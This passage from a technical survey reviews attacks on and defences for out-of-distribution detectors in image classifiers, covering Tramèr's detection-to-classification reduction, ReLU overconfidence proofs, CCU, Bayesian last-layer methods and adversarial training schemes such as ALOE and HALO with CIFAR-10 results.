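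Here X is the batch, Δ the set of perturbations $\delta_j$, and G a guide set of natural images. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the similarity of layer-i features within each set with their similarity across the two sets, and is zero when both sets follow the same distribution. The loss L is small when image j gets the attacker's chosen wrong label $t_j$. The weight γ balances the two aims.

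When an attack targeted only the fifth layer of a CIFAR-10 network, a test on batches of 100 images detected it 3% of the time at that layer but every time at the fourteenth. When the attack targeted all layers, tests at individual layers detected it at most 3% of the time, and the network still gave 97% of the altered images the intended wrong label. The attack also worked on detectors that inspect single images. FPR95, which is 95% for random guessing, rose from 40% under ordinary PGD to 95% for the kernel-density detector, and from 34% to 92% for one that fits a mixture of Gaussians to each class.

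Kaya and colleagues then ran the same attack on an outlier detector, ReAct, which caps unusually large activations in the last hidden layer before computing the energy score. On a CIFAR-10 network, ReAct wrongly accepted 19% of images of house numbers at the usual threshold. Perturbations of at most 0.01, with CIFAR-10 images as the guide set, raised that to 95%. This attack is easier than one that alters an image of a cat, because an outlier only has to pass the detector, whatever label the network gives it.

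With a large batch of 2,000 altered CIFAR-10 images, half for tuning and half for testing, a distributional test detected the attack 78% of the time, with 4% false alarms. The altered images therefore followed a slightly different distribution from natural ones, but a detector has to judge one image at a time, and the differences in a single image were too small to be of much use. The attack was also weaker without access to the target network. When the experimenters built the images on one residual network and used them against another, the second network gave 46% of them the intended label, but the test on the best layer detected batches of 100 in 84% of cases.

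### What counts as the right answer

Lee and colleagues count it as a success when a detector flags an altered image of a cat, but Li, Chang and Chen (2025) count it as an error in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*. They argue that treating perturbed familiar images as outliers causes needless alarms, so they train their detector to accept these images and reject outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, they report 14.9% lower FPR95 and 7.5% higher AUC than ATD, the adversarially trained detector of Azizmalayeri and colleagues. These results are averaged over one test without an attack and five with different attacks.

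Some experiments count flagging a perturbed in-distribution image as correct, while others count it as an error. Their scores can't be compared, since a detector that flags every such image would score very well in the first kind and very badly in the second. Accepting a perturbed image is useful only if the classifier still labels it correctly, so a system that never flags these images also needs a robust classifier.

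Lorenz and colleagues tried to settle the definition. They keep Chen and colleagues' rule that a perturbed familiar image is still familiar, and add a condition on the classifier's attention map $A_C$, a heat map of the regions that contributed most to its decision. For a clean image $x$ and its adversarial version $x'$, they require

$$A_C(x) \neq A_C(x')$$

Under this definition, adversarial examples are perturbed versions of familiar data, not inputs from a completely different distribution. This agrees with OpenOOD's rule that the true label decides whether an input is out-of-distribution. But the added condition doesn't separate attacks from harmless changes, because a little camera noise will usually alter a heat map slightly too. In their own measurements, many DeepFool images had heat maps very similar to the originals'. The definition also conflicts with their benchmark, which counts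 a detector as failing when it accepts an adversarial image, even though an outlier detector should accept familiar data.

### A robust detector would yield a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines robustness for classifiers that can refuse to label an image. Such a classifier is robust around a familiar image $x$ at radius ε if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every image within distance ε of $x$, either gives the correct label or refuses. If $x$ shows a cat, the classifier may label an altered version "cat" or refuse it, but may not label it "dog". A classifier that refuses every image is not robust under this definition, because it must label $x$ itself.

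Refusing looks easier than finding the right label. Tramèr proves that it is at most a little easier. From any such detector, one can build a classifier that never refuses and is robust at radius ε/2. Given a possibly altered image $\hat{x}$, the classifier works as follows:

1. It runs the detector on $\hat{x}$ and, if the detector gives a label, returns that label.
2. If the detector refuses, it searches the ball of radius ε/2 around $\hat{x}$ for any image $x'$ that the detector accepts, and returns the label of $x'$.
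3. If there is no such image, it returns a random label.

Suppose the attacker moved a cat $x$ by at most ε/2. If the detector refuses the result, the search can't come back empty, because the original cat lies within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image, but the triangle inequality limits how far that image is from the original:

$$d(x,x') \;\le\; d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \;\le\; \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

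Within ε of the cat image, the detector either rejects an input or labels it "cat". It accepted $x'$, so the label of $x'$ must be "cat". Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

Nobody knows how to reliably solve the optimisation problem of finding an accepted image in the ball, or establishing that there is none, for a neural network. The classifier is therefore an explicit procedure, but it would be far too slow to use. Tramèr also proves a converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into an equally inefficient detector robust at ε. The detector refuses any image with a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. It may refuse some clean images, so its clean accuracy can be as low as the classifier's robust accuracy.

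Even an impractical classifier can be used to check published claims. The construction needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and Tramèr argues that robust classification is limited more by data than by computation. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks can resist attacks on all of their training images, but at a radius of 4/255 the best network trained without extra data resisted attacks on only about 79% of new images. A detector's claimed robustness is therefore suspect if it implies a classifier that does much better than this. The argument is not conclusive, because nobody has proved that extra computation at test time can't help.

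Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known in 2021. One of the 12 was the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues. Its reported error rates on CIFAR-10 correspond to a robust accuracy of at least 81% against perturbations of size 20/255. This implies a classifier with the same accuracy at 10/255, where the best known classifier reached 59%. Lee and colleagues did not claim this robustness. They measured performance on fixed attacks, and Tramèr treats their figures as estimates of worst-case performance, which is what a robustness claim would need. The likely explanation for the gap is that a better attack would lower the 81%.

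Certified detectors and certified classifiers have similar robust accuracy when the detector's perturbation radius is twice the classifier's. The certified detector that Sheikholeslami and colleagues published in 2021 had a robust accuracy of 37% at 8/255, and a leading certified classifier had 39% at 4/255. With both radii doubled, the figures were 32% and 33%.

### Why the argument does not cover outliers

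Tramèr's definition covers only images that have a correct label. A house number has none, so the detector must instead refuse the image and everything near it. If it does, the search in step 2 finds nothing and the classifier returns a random label. The detector's behaviour around house numbers therefore does not help in labelling a cat. ProoD is a practical example, since it has proven limits around outliers but no protection for perturbed familiar images.

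A detector that catches adversarial examples can still miss out-of-distribution inputs. A robust classifier might label a house number "truck" and give every image in the surrounding ball the same label. The detector built from that classifier refuses only images with a differently labelled neighbour, so it would accept the house number.

The difficulty returns if a detector must also accept every perturbed familiar image, as Li, Chang and Chen want. It then has to label every image within ε of a familiar image "familiar" and every image within ε of an outlier "unfamiliar", which is robust classification with two classes. Refusing an image now means labelling it "unfamiliar", which can be wrong, so the detector has to be right at the full radius ε, not just at ε/2. How hard this is depends on the outliers. If a familiar image and an outlier were less than 2ε apart, some image would lie within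 ε of both, and no detector could treat it correctly. At ε = 8/255, the two images would have to differ by less than 16 grey levels in every pixel value, which is rare for photographs of different things. A detector that flags perturbed familiar images along with outliers avoids the two-class problem, but Tramèr's reduction then applies to its performance on the familiar images.

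## Can a network be guaranteed to lose confidence far from its training data?

Most of the attacks so far make small changes to an image. ReLU networks, the most common kind, can be highly confident about inputs very far from everything in their training data, such as an image a thousand times brighter than any in the training set. A classifier should at least be unsure about such inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number drives a ReLU network's confidence towards 100%.

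### Why confidence rises along a ray

Suppose a classifier has two classes and a single number x as its input, with logits 2x and x. Its confidence for positive x is

$$\frac{e^{2x}}{e^{2x}+e^{x}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The confidence is 73% at x = 1 and 99.995% at x = 10. It rises because the gap between the logits grows with x, whether or not the training data contained anything near 10.

The proof shows that a real ReLU network ends up in the same situation:

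1. The network has finitely many linear regions, and each is convex, so the straight line between two points of a region stays inside it.
2. Take an input x and follow the ray αx as α grows. The ray can't leave a region and come back later, because convexity would place the stretch in between inside the region too. It therefore crosses finitely many boundaries and stays in the last region for ever.
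3. In that last region, the logits are $f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,v_k^{\top}x + a_k$, where the slopes $v_k$ and constants $a_k$ no longer change.
4. Let c be the class with the largest $v_k^{\top}x$. Its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α, so every exponential in the denominator below shrinks to zero and the confidence tends to 1:

$$p_c(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\neq c} e^{-\alpha (v_c-v_k)^{\top}x\,-\,(a_c-a_k)}}$$

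The theorem requires that no two classes have identical slopes in the same region. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine identical slopes occurring in a normally trained network. The word "almost" excludes the rare inputs for which two classes tie exactly for the largest slope.

Dividing the logits by a temperature, as ODIN does, only moves the overconfidence farther from the training data. With T = 1000, the two-class example reaches 99.995% confidence at x = 10,000 instead of x = 10. Training can also move it farther out. Hein and colleagues scaled up images of uniform noise until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 8.1 for a normally trained network and 45.3 for one trained with ACET, their proposed method. On CIFAR-100, it was 9.9 for both.

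Some classifiers, such as radial basis function networks, do lose confidence far from their training data. Each logit in such a network is a weighted sum of terms $e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}$, one for each training point $x_i$. Far from all the training points, every term is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and the confidence is close to 1/K. Hein and colleagues also proved this, and concluded that the ReLU architecture causes the overconfidence and that only changing the architecture can remove it.

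### Attaching densities to the softmax

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, made such a change. Their method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), keeps the ReLU network and adds two probability densities over images, $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ for familiar images and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ for outliers. If $p_k(x)$ is the network's own probability for class k, CCU outputs

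$$\hat p_k(x) = \frac{p_k(x)\,p_{\text{in}}(x) + \frac{1}{K}\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

This is Bayes' rule, assuming that an outlier is equally likely to get any label and that outliers are as common as familiar images. The general version weights $p_{\text{out}}$ by the expected ratio of outliers to familiar inputs, but Meinke and Hein set that ratio to one in their experiments. The output is nearly the network's own where $p_{\text{in}}$ is much larger than $p_{\text{out}}$, and nearly uniform where it is much smaller. The densities affect the confidence but never the order of the classes, so the chosen label stays the same.

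Each density is a mixture of 100 Gaussians:

$$p_{\text{in}}(x) = \sum_{j}\alpha_j\,e^{-d(x,\mu_j)^2/2\sigma_j^2},\qquad p_{\text{out}}(x) = \sum_{l}\beta_l\,e^{-d(x,\nu_l)^2/2\theta_l^2}$$

The centres $\mu_j$ and $\nu_l$ are points in pixel space, $\sigma_j$ and $\theta_l$ are the widths, and $d$ is a Mahalanobis-type distance computed on pixels rather than features. Flows and autoencoders describe images better, but Meinke and Hein chose Gaussians because they could control how a Gaussian behaves far from the data.

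They train the network and both mixtures together by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\log \hat p_y(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[\tfrac1K\sum_k\log\hat p_k(x')\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\log\hat p(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\log\hat p(x')\big]$$

where $\hat p(x)$ is the average of the two densities. The first two terms are the outlier-exposure objective with $\hat p_k$ in place of $p_k$, and the last two fit the mixtures to the images. The training outliers come from 80 Million Tiny Images. After every gradient step, the training procedure raises any outlier width $\theta_l$ that has fallen below twice the largest familiar width.

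The guarantee depends on that last step. Let $r(x) = p_{\text{in}}(x)/p_{\text{out}}(x)$. The network's own probability can't exceed 1, so

$$\hat p_k(x) \;\le\; \frac1K\cdot\frac{1+K\,r(x)}{1+r(x)}$$

A wide Gaussian falls off more slowly than a narrow one, so $p_{\text{in}}$ becomes negligible compared with $p_{\text{out}}$ far from the data. There, $r(x)$ tends to zero and the limit on confidence tends to 1/K. If $p_{\text{in}}$ were the wider of the two, $r(x)$ would grow with distance and the network would be overconfident again.

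A one-dimensional example with ten classes shows how fast the limit on confidence falls. Let the two densities be Gaussians with the same centre, with width 1 for familiar inputs and 2 for outliers, so that $r = 2e^{-0.375d^2}$ at distance $d$ from the centre. The confidence can then be at most 70% at the centre, 38% at distance 2, 16% at distance 3 and 10.4% at distance 4. A limit of 70% at the centre would be too low for familiar inputs, but it is that low only because the example has one dimension. With 3,072 pixel values, the factor 2 in $r$ becomes $2^{3072}$, so the limit near the data is practically 100%.

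The bound holds whatever the network outputs, so even an attacker with complete control over $p_k(x)$ can't raise the confidence above it without changing the ratio of the densities.

CCU also kept most of the accuracy and detection performance of ordinary methods. Trained on CIFAR-10, it had an AUC of 94.2 on CIFAR-100 and 98.2 on house numbers, slightly below outlier exposure at 95.3 and 98.8. Its test error rose from 5.6% to 5.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.3% to 25.9% on CIFAR-100, so Meinke and Hein's description of the method as having no loss in test accuracy is nearly true for CIFAR-10 but not for CIFAR-100.

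### A certificate for balls around noise

The same formula gives a limit for a whole ball. Within distance R of an image $x_0$, a familiar centre can come closer by at most R and an outlier centre can recede by at most R. Assuming both happen for all centres at once gives an upper bound on the density ratio:

$$b(R) = \frac{\sum_j \alpha_j\,e^{-\max\{d(x_0,\mu_j)-R,\;0\}^2/2\sigma_j^2}}{\sum_l \beta_l\,e^{-(d(x_0,\nu_l)+R)^2/2\theta_l^2}}$$

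Replacing $r(x)$ with $b(R)$ in the confidence limit makes the limit hold for every image in the ball. Since $b(R)$ grows with $R$, one can also fix the limit and search for the largest radius that satisfies it.

Meinke and Hein did this for 200 images of uniform noise per training set, with a confidence limit of 1.1 times the minimum, or 11% for CIFAR-10. They then attacked CCU and nine other detectors inside these balls, with 500 steps of PGD and 50 random restarts. The AUC on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.0 for the normally trained network, outlier exposure, ODIN and a single-layer Mahalanobis detector. It was 99.9 for ACET and 100 for CCU. If every attacked image had reached its proven limit, CCU's AUC would still have been 94.7.

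The comparison favours CCU, because its own certificate determined the size and shape of the balls. The balls are also large, and some of the attacked images look quite different from the noise they started from. Meinke and Hein checked that no ball contained a training or test image.

The 11% limit is less useful with a fixed threshold. CCU gave 529 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images a confidence below 11%, so a threshold that accepts 95% of test images must lie below 11%. Proving that the noise stays under 11% therefore doesn't prove that the detector rejects it. In practice the detector would have rejected all of the attacked noise images, since each had a lower confidence than every test image. A smaller ball would also have a lower proven limit.

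### Outliers that resemble the training data

Photographs of unfamiliar objects are a much harder case than noise. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained CCU on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture as GOOD and attacked it with l-infinity perturbations of at most 0.01. The table gives the AUC, with an outlier-exposed network for comparison.

| Outliers | CCU, clean | CCU, attacked | Outlier exposure, attacked |
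|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 100.0 | 100.0 | 75.7 |
| LSUN classrooms | 99.3 | 38.2 | 20.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.0 | 23.3 | 11.0 |
| SVHN | 97.1 | 14.8 | 3.7 |

Under attack, CCU still detects noise perfectly but does far worse than chance on all three sets of photographs. It also isn't always better than outlier exposure. With handwritten digits as the familiar images and handwritten letters as the outliers, an attack of radius 0.3 reduced CCU's AUC from 92.9 to 3.1, while the outlier-exposed network's AUC was still 50.9.

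The formula suggests why. If a photograph of a chimpanzee has a much higher density under $p_{\text{in}}$ than under $p_{\text{out}}$, CCU's output is close to its network's output, which an attacker can manipulate. Meinke and colleagues say that Gaussian mixtures are not powerful enough for complex image classification, so CCU gives no guarantee for outliers close to the training data. Their later detector, ProoD, has low confidence far from the training data and proven limits on its confidence around nearby outliers.

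CCU's guaranteed AUC in this test was 0 on all four outlier sets. The attack did succeed on photographs, but it failed on noise, where the guarantee was 0 because the proof is loose. CCU proves its limits on confidence for balls in the distance $d$, whereas the attacker moves in an l-infinity ball, which is a cube. The distance $d$ stretches space in directions where familiar images vary little, by up to 1,000 times as much as in the direction where they vary most. A CCU ball must therefore be very large to be certain to contain the whole cube. Even for noise, the proven limit for such a ball was higher than the confidence of any CIFAR-10 test image.

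### Treating the weights as uncertain

A Bayesian approach avoids the need for a model of the outliers. Ordinary training produces a single set of weights. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) instead put a Gaussian distribution over the weights and average the predictions over it. They show that doing this in the last layer alone is enough to limit confidence far from the training data.

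For two classes, let $h(x)$ be the features entering the last layer, and let the last layer's weights have mean $m$ and covariance $S$. The logit is then uncertain too, with mean $m^{\top}h(x)$ and variance $h(x)^{\top}S\,h(x)$. To a good approximation, averaging over the weights gives a confidence of $1/(1+e^{-|z(x)|})$, where

$$z(x) = \frac{m^{\top}h(x)}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\,h(x)^{\top}S\,h(x)}}$$

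When the input is scaled by α, the features eventually grow in proportion to α, and so does the numerator. The variance grows in proportion to α², so its square root grows in proportion to α too. The factors of α cancel, and $|z|$ approaches a constant no larger than $\lVert m\rVert/\sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}/8}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $S$.

The method needs no retraining, because a Laplace approximation takes the trained weights as the mean and computes the covariance from the curvature of the training loss around them. Since $z(x)$ is zero exactly where the original logit is zero, the boundary between the classes doesn't move and accuracy stays the same.

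The theorem only guarantees that the confidence stays below some number smaller than 1, which may be very close to 1. In the two-class example with logits 2x and x, the logits differ by x times a weight of 1. If that weight has a standard deviation of 1, the confidence at great distances is 83%. With a standard deviation of 0.5 it is 96%, and with 0.1 it is above 99.9999%. A detector that accepts everything above 80% would accept distant inputs in all three cases.

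An operator can lower the limit by assuming a larger variance for the weights before training, but that also lowers the confidence on familiar inputs. The proof covers only two classes. Kristiadi and colleagues report good results from tests with more classes, but they had no theorem for that case.

In a second paper, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) removed the positive limit. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* traces the limit to the variance, which grows only with the square of the distance when the network has finitely many features. They add the equivalent of infinitely many ReLU features using a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Its variance grows with the cube of the distance, so the denominator of $z$ grows like $\alpha^{1.5}$ while the numerator still grows like $\alpha$. As a result, $z$ shrinks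 to zero and the confidence falls to its minimum. They report that the addition does not affect predictions near the data and can be applied to an already trained Bayesian network with little computation.

The table shows the two-class example as $x$ increases. The third column uses a weight with standard deviation 1, and the last column adds $x^3$ to the variance. The added term only illustrates cubic growth, and unlike the real construction, it also slightly lowers confidence near zero.

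| x | Fixed weight | Gaussian weight | With cubic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 70.0% | 67.9% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 82.9% | 61.8% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 83.1% | 51.3% |

Neither result limits what an attacker can do near an outlier. The features in $z(x)$ come from an ordinary ReLU network, so a small perturbation can still shift them until the logit has a large mean and a small variance. As Meinke and colleagues note, these Bayesian guarantees do not guarantee robustness.

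### How far away can an image be?

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem about ReLU networks doesn't directly apply to images, because it needs inputs that can grow without limit and pixel values stop at 1. An image with even one value at 1 can't be scaled up and remain valid. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, noise images scaled by the median factor of 8.1 had values of up to about 8.

They therefore repeated the experiment and clipped the scaled noise back to the valid range. The normally trained CIFAR-10 network had a confidence above 95% on 99.9% of the clipped images, while the ACET network did so on 3.4% of them. Strange but valid images can therefore produce the same overconfidence. The theorem doesn't explain this result, because clipping takes an image off the ray. After scaling by 8.1, every original value above 0.12 is clipped to 1, so about 88% of the values in a uniform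 noise image end up at full brightness, and the picture is mostly white with scattered coloured specks.

The limited range also weakens the guarantees. Two valid CIFAR-sized images can differ by at most 55.4 in Euclidean distance, and a guarantee about the limit at infinity may not constrain confidence on an image 20 units from the data. For networks without constant terms, Kristiadi and colleagues prove that confidence stays below its limit beyond some finite scaling factor, but the theorem doesn't specify that factor. CCU is better in this respect, because its bounds apply at a stated distance and its certified balls were centred on valid noise images.

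An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.01 can get far from the training data only by starting from an image that is already far from it. A guarantee like CCU's could help if the attacker starts from noise, but not if they start from a photograph, which is just as easy. Behaviour far from the training data matters more when inputs have no fixed range. For example, a laboratory value entered in the wrong unit can be a thousand times too large. The argument about regions applies along any straight line, not just rays from the origin, so a single faulty measurement could be enough to make a ReLU network highly confident.

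### Distance guarantees since 2025

Recent work on distance has mostly dealt with other kinds of model. *Distance-Aware Error for Spline Networks* (2025) calls an uncertainty estimate distance-aware if it always increases with distance to the nearest training point. One simple estimate of this kind assumes that neither the true function nor the model changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance. Moving a distance $d$ away from a training point can then increase the model's error by at most $2Ld$. The guarantee depends on the assumed $L$, and nobody knows a useful value for a function such as "does this image show a truck?", where a small change in the right pixels can matter.

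*Draining Fictitious Knots* (2026) points out that checking distance-awareness at every possible input is intractable, so it measures the fraction of sampled directions along which uncertainty rises away from the nearest training point. A high fraction suggests that the network will be less confident on accidental outliers, but an attacker can search for a direction along which uncertainty does not rise.

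Densities over a network's features offer a guarantee closer to CCU's. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a model that predicts the responses of single cells, relies on a theorem from an earlier method, NatPN. The theorem uses the same last region as the proof of Hein and colleagues. Along almost any ray, the features eventually go to infinity, where a density with bounded derivatives must tend to zero. The theorem also assumes that the features' slopes in each region are linearly independent, which fails if, for example, one feature is constant there. Like the Bayesian results, it describes only the limit. Fort's attack on the Mahalanobis score showed that a small perturbation can easily pull an outlier's features towards a familiar class.

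Even a perfect measure of distance would sometimes reject the wrong inputs. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) trained models on 0.61 of a period of a repeating pattern and tested them far outside that range. For about 56% of the distant queries, the training data determined the answer, provided one knew that the pattern repeats. These queries were on average farther from the training data (1.16) than those whose answers were not determined (0.82), so a detector based on distance would have rejected the answerable queries more readily. A photograph of a truck in very unusual colours is also far from the training images but still shows a truck, so such a detector could wrongly reject it if the true label decides what counts as an outlier.

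A statistical certificate limits the error rate over a whole population of inputs, without measuring how far each one is from the training data. *ShiftGuard* (2026) tested this on CIFAR-10 with 250 labelled images for calibration and a target of 5% risk. The methods that used feature distance could not be certified at that level, but the experiment used a single training run and a simple distance to the centre of the predicted class. *ShiftGuard*'s certificates assume that new images come from the same population as the calibration images, so they don't apply to the distant inputs that CCU and the Bayesian methods were designed for.

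## Does training on perturbed outliers make a detector robust?

Outlier exposure trains a network to assign low confidence to each training outlier, but its confidence can still rise steeply for slightly altered versions of that outlier. The most direct remedy is to attack the outliers during training and train the network to assign low confidence to the attacked versions too. Researchers had already used this method, called adversarial training, to make classifiers robust to perturbed in-distribution images.

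### The min-max problem

The simplest version takes the outlier-exposure loss and inserts a maximum:

$$\min_\theta\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\, -\tfrac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x'+\delta)\Big]$$

The inner maximum finds the perturbation that moves the network's output on a training outlier $x'$ farthest from equal probabilities. The outer minimum adjusts the network's weights θ so that even this output is close to equal. One training step goes as follows:

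1. Draw a batch of familiar images and a batch of training outliers.
2. With the weights fixed, run a few steps of PGD on each outlier from a random starting point, to raise the outlier term.
3. With the perturbations fixed, compute the loss on the familiar images and the perturbed outliers.
4. Change the weights by one gradient step that lowers this loss, and discard the perturbations.

Training has to recompute the perturbations at every step because the weights keep changing. In the earlier linear example, a small perturbation raised the confidence on an outlier from 10% to 71%. The outlier-exposure loss at the original image is at its minimum of log 10, or 2.30, so the gradient there is zero. At the perturbed image the loss is 3.11, and the gradient step lowers it.

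PGD gives only a lower bound on the highest loss an allowed perturbation can cause. A low training loss may therefore mean that no harmful perturbation exists, or that PGD no longer finds the ones that do. The second case is called gradient masking, and only different or stronger attacks can rule it out.

### ACET, ATOM, ALOE and RATIO

The table describes four early methods that apply this idea in different ways. It follows the account in *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025), whose own method builds on these four.

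| Method | Familiar images in training | Training outliers | Desired output on outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACET | Clean | Perturbed | Equal probabilities |
| ATOM | Clean | Selected, some perturbed | An extra class |
| ALOE | Perturbed, l-infinity | Perturbed, l-infinity | Equal probabilities |
| RATIO | Perturbed, l2 | Perturbed, l2 | Equal probabilities |

ACET, from Hein and colleagues, uses the loss above. ATOM, from the same five researchers as ALOE, gives the classifier a class K + 1 for outliers and rejects an input when that class's probability is high enough, so an attacker has to lower this one probability.

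ATOM also chooses which outliers to train on, because most of them soon contribute little to training. If the network gives an outlier a probability of 0.999 of belonging to the extra class, the loss is 0.001, while at a probability of 0.5 it is 0.69. A random batch can consist almost entirely of outliers with very low loss.

Neither ACET nor ATOM perturbs familiar images, so an attacker may still be able to get those refused. ALOE and RATIO therefore put a maximum into the first term too:

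$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\Big[\max_{\delta}\,-\log p_y(x+\delta)\Big]$$

This attack targets the label rather than the detection score, but resisting it protects both. The confidence is always at least as high as the probability of the right class, so if that probability stays high throughout the ball of allowed perturbations, the confidence does too. RATIO uses the same loss as ALOE but limits the perturbation with a different norm.

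Chen and colleagues compared ALOE with variants that omit parts of it, which shows how much the perturbed outliers contribute. They trained on CIFAR-10 with 80 Million Tiny Images as outliers, and attacked both familiar images and outliers with ten steps of PGD at 1/255. They averaged the results over six outlier sets.

| Training | Clean AUC | Attacked AUC | Attacked FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 98.5 | 25.1 | 100.0 |
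| Perturbed familiar images, no outliers | 87.2 | 66.7 | 98.4 |
| Perturbed familiar images, clean outliers | 97.8 | 78.4 | 88.9 |
| ALOE | 98.3 | 91.3 | 54.0 |
| ALOE, scored with ODIN | 98.6 | 92.7 | 41.6 |

Training on perturbed outliers as well as perturbed familiar images, as ALOE does, raised the AUC under attack from 78.4 to 91.3 without worsening detection of clean outliers. ALOE still accepted more than half of the attacked outliers at the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of familiar images. It accepted only 0.7% on traffic signs but 92% on CIFAR-100, where its AUC was 61.2. On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 4/255, it accepted 82.5% and its AUC was 75.5.

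The inventors based these claims on one training run per method and a short attack. Later attacks overturned some of the early claims for this family of methods.

### HALO: separate terms for clean and perturbed images

ALOE trains only on the perturbed version of each image. Lyons Keenan and colleagues instead start from TRADES, a way of training robust classifiers that has one loss term for accuracy on the clean image and another for stability under attack. Their method, HALO, does this for familiar images and outliers in a single network. Writing $p(x)$ for the whole list of class probabilities and U for equal probabilities, the two losses are

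$$\ell_{\text{in}}(x,y) = -\log p_y(x) + \beta \max_{\delta}\text{KL}\big(p(x),\,p(x+\delta)\big) - \gamma\log p_{\tilde y}(\tilde x)$$

$$\ell_{\text{out}}(x') = \text{KL}\big(p(x'),\,U\big) + \beta \max_{\delta}\text{KL}\big(p(x'),\,p(x'+\delta)\big)$$

and the network minimises the average of $\ell_{\text{in}}$ plus η times the average of $\ell_{\text{out}}$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\text{KL}(p,q)=\sum_k p_k\log(p_k/q_k)$, measures how much two lists of probabilities differ, and is zero when they are the same.

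The stability terms in the two losses look the same but lead to opposite attacks. Training pushes the network's output on a clean outlier towards equal probabilities, so the perturbation that changes it most makes the outlier look familiar. Training pushes the output on a clean familiar image towards certainty, so the perturbation that changes it most makes the network doubtful or wrong.

Adversarial training tends to push the boundaries between classes farther from the training images than robustness at radius ε requires, which reduces accuracy. The last term of $\ell_{\text{in}}$, the helper term, corrects this. It trains HALO on inputs with the perturbation doubled, $\tilde x = x + 2\delta$, using the label $\tilde y$ that a normally trained network assigns to $x+\delta$. For example, if δ makes that network classify a cat as a dog, HALO should still classify $x+\delta$ as a cat, but the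 helper term trains it to classify $x+2\delta$ as a dog.

Using points in a plane, Azizmalayeri and colleagues showed that protecting a detector against perturbations of one kind of input, familiar or outlier, can weaken it against perturbations of the other. In a similar test, Lyons Keenan and colleagues later placed two familiar classes and the outliers far enough apart for a perfectly robust detector to exist. Only the network trained with both stability terms handled every permitted perturbation correctly.

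### The methods at eight grey levels

For the main comparison, they trained HALO and its competitors on CIFAR-10, most of them with the same small residual network. Adversarial training used ten PGD steps at 8/255. They then attacked the detectors with 40 steps at the same radius, adjusting the objective for detectors such as ATOM that have their own score. HALO uses the GEN score, which closely resembles the entropy that the attack targets. The table gives the AUC averaged over six outlier sets.

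| Method | Clean | Familiar images attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 96.6 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| ATOM | 96.7 | 9.5 | 64.6 | 0.5 |
| TRADES, no outliers | 72.0 | 57.6 | 60.5 | 46.1 |
| ALOE | 76.5 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 35.9 |
| ATD | 88.0 | 66.1 | 72.3 | 48.9 |
| HALO | 91.1 | 77.8 | 79.6 | 61.8 |

Under attack, ALOE did no better here than TRADES, which was trained without outliers. ALOE's advantage at 1/255 therefore did not carry over to this radius, but because the radius is eight times larger, the results don't contradict the claims made at 1/255.

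Training on perturbed outliers can still help a great deal at this radius, as another experiment in the same paper shows. Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared TRADES with a version of HALO without the helper term, choosing settings that gave both about the same robust classification accuracy. The outlier terms raised the average AUC from 71.9 to 90.2 on clean outliers, from 60.8 to 77.9 on attacked outliers, and from 46.3 to 58.8 when both inliers and outliers were attacked. Adding the helper term raised that last figure by less than two points. ALOE's weaker result therefore probably comes from the form and weighting of its loss.

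HALO's lead over ATD is less secure. ATD, from Azizmalayeri and colleagues, scores inputs with a second network that works on the features of a robust classifier. They trained that classifier with extra images, but the comparison in the table was run without them. When both methods had the extra images, HALO averaged 60.8 and ATD 59.1 with both sides attacked. Much of ATD's average comes from handwritten digits, where it scored 95.9, and HALO scored higher on the other five outlier sets.

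Several checks suggest that HALO's robustness isn't only gradient masking. When both sides were attacked, increasing the attack from 5 to 120 steps lowered the average AUC only from 63.1 to 61.8. If the gradients were useless, a 1,000-step black-box search should beat PGD, but it was much weaker. Using the confidence score, the AUC on house numbers was 80.8 after the search and 57.5 after PGD. Perturbations made for ATD were also weaker. HALO's inventors ran all of these attacks, so someone else might still find a stronger one.

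### Where the gains disappear

HALO reached an AUC of 94.3 and ALOE 53.9 when traffic signs were the familiar images, surface textures were the outliers, and the attacker perturbed both at 8/255. This is a favourable case because traffic signs within a class look alike and look little like textures.

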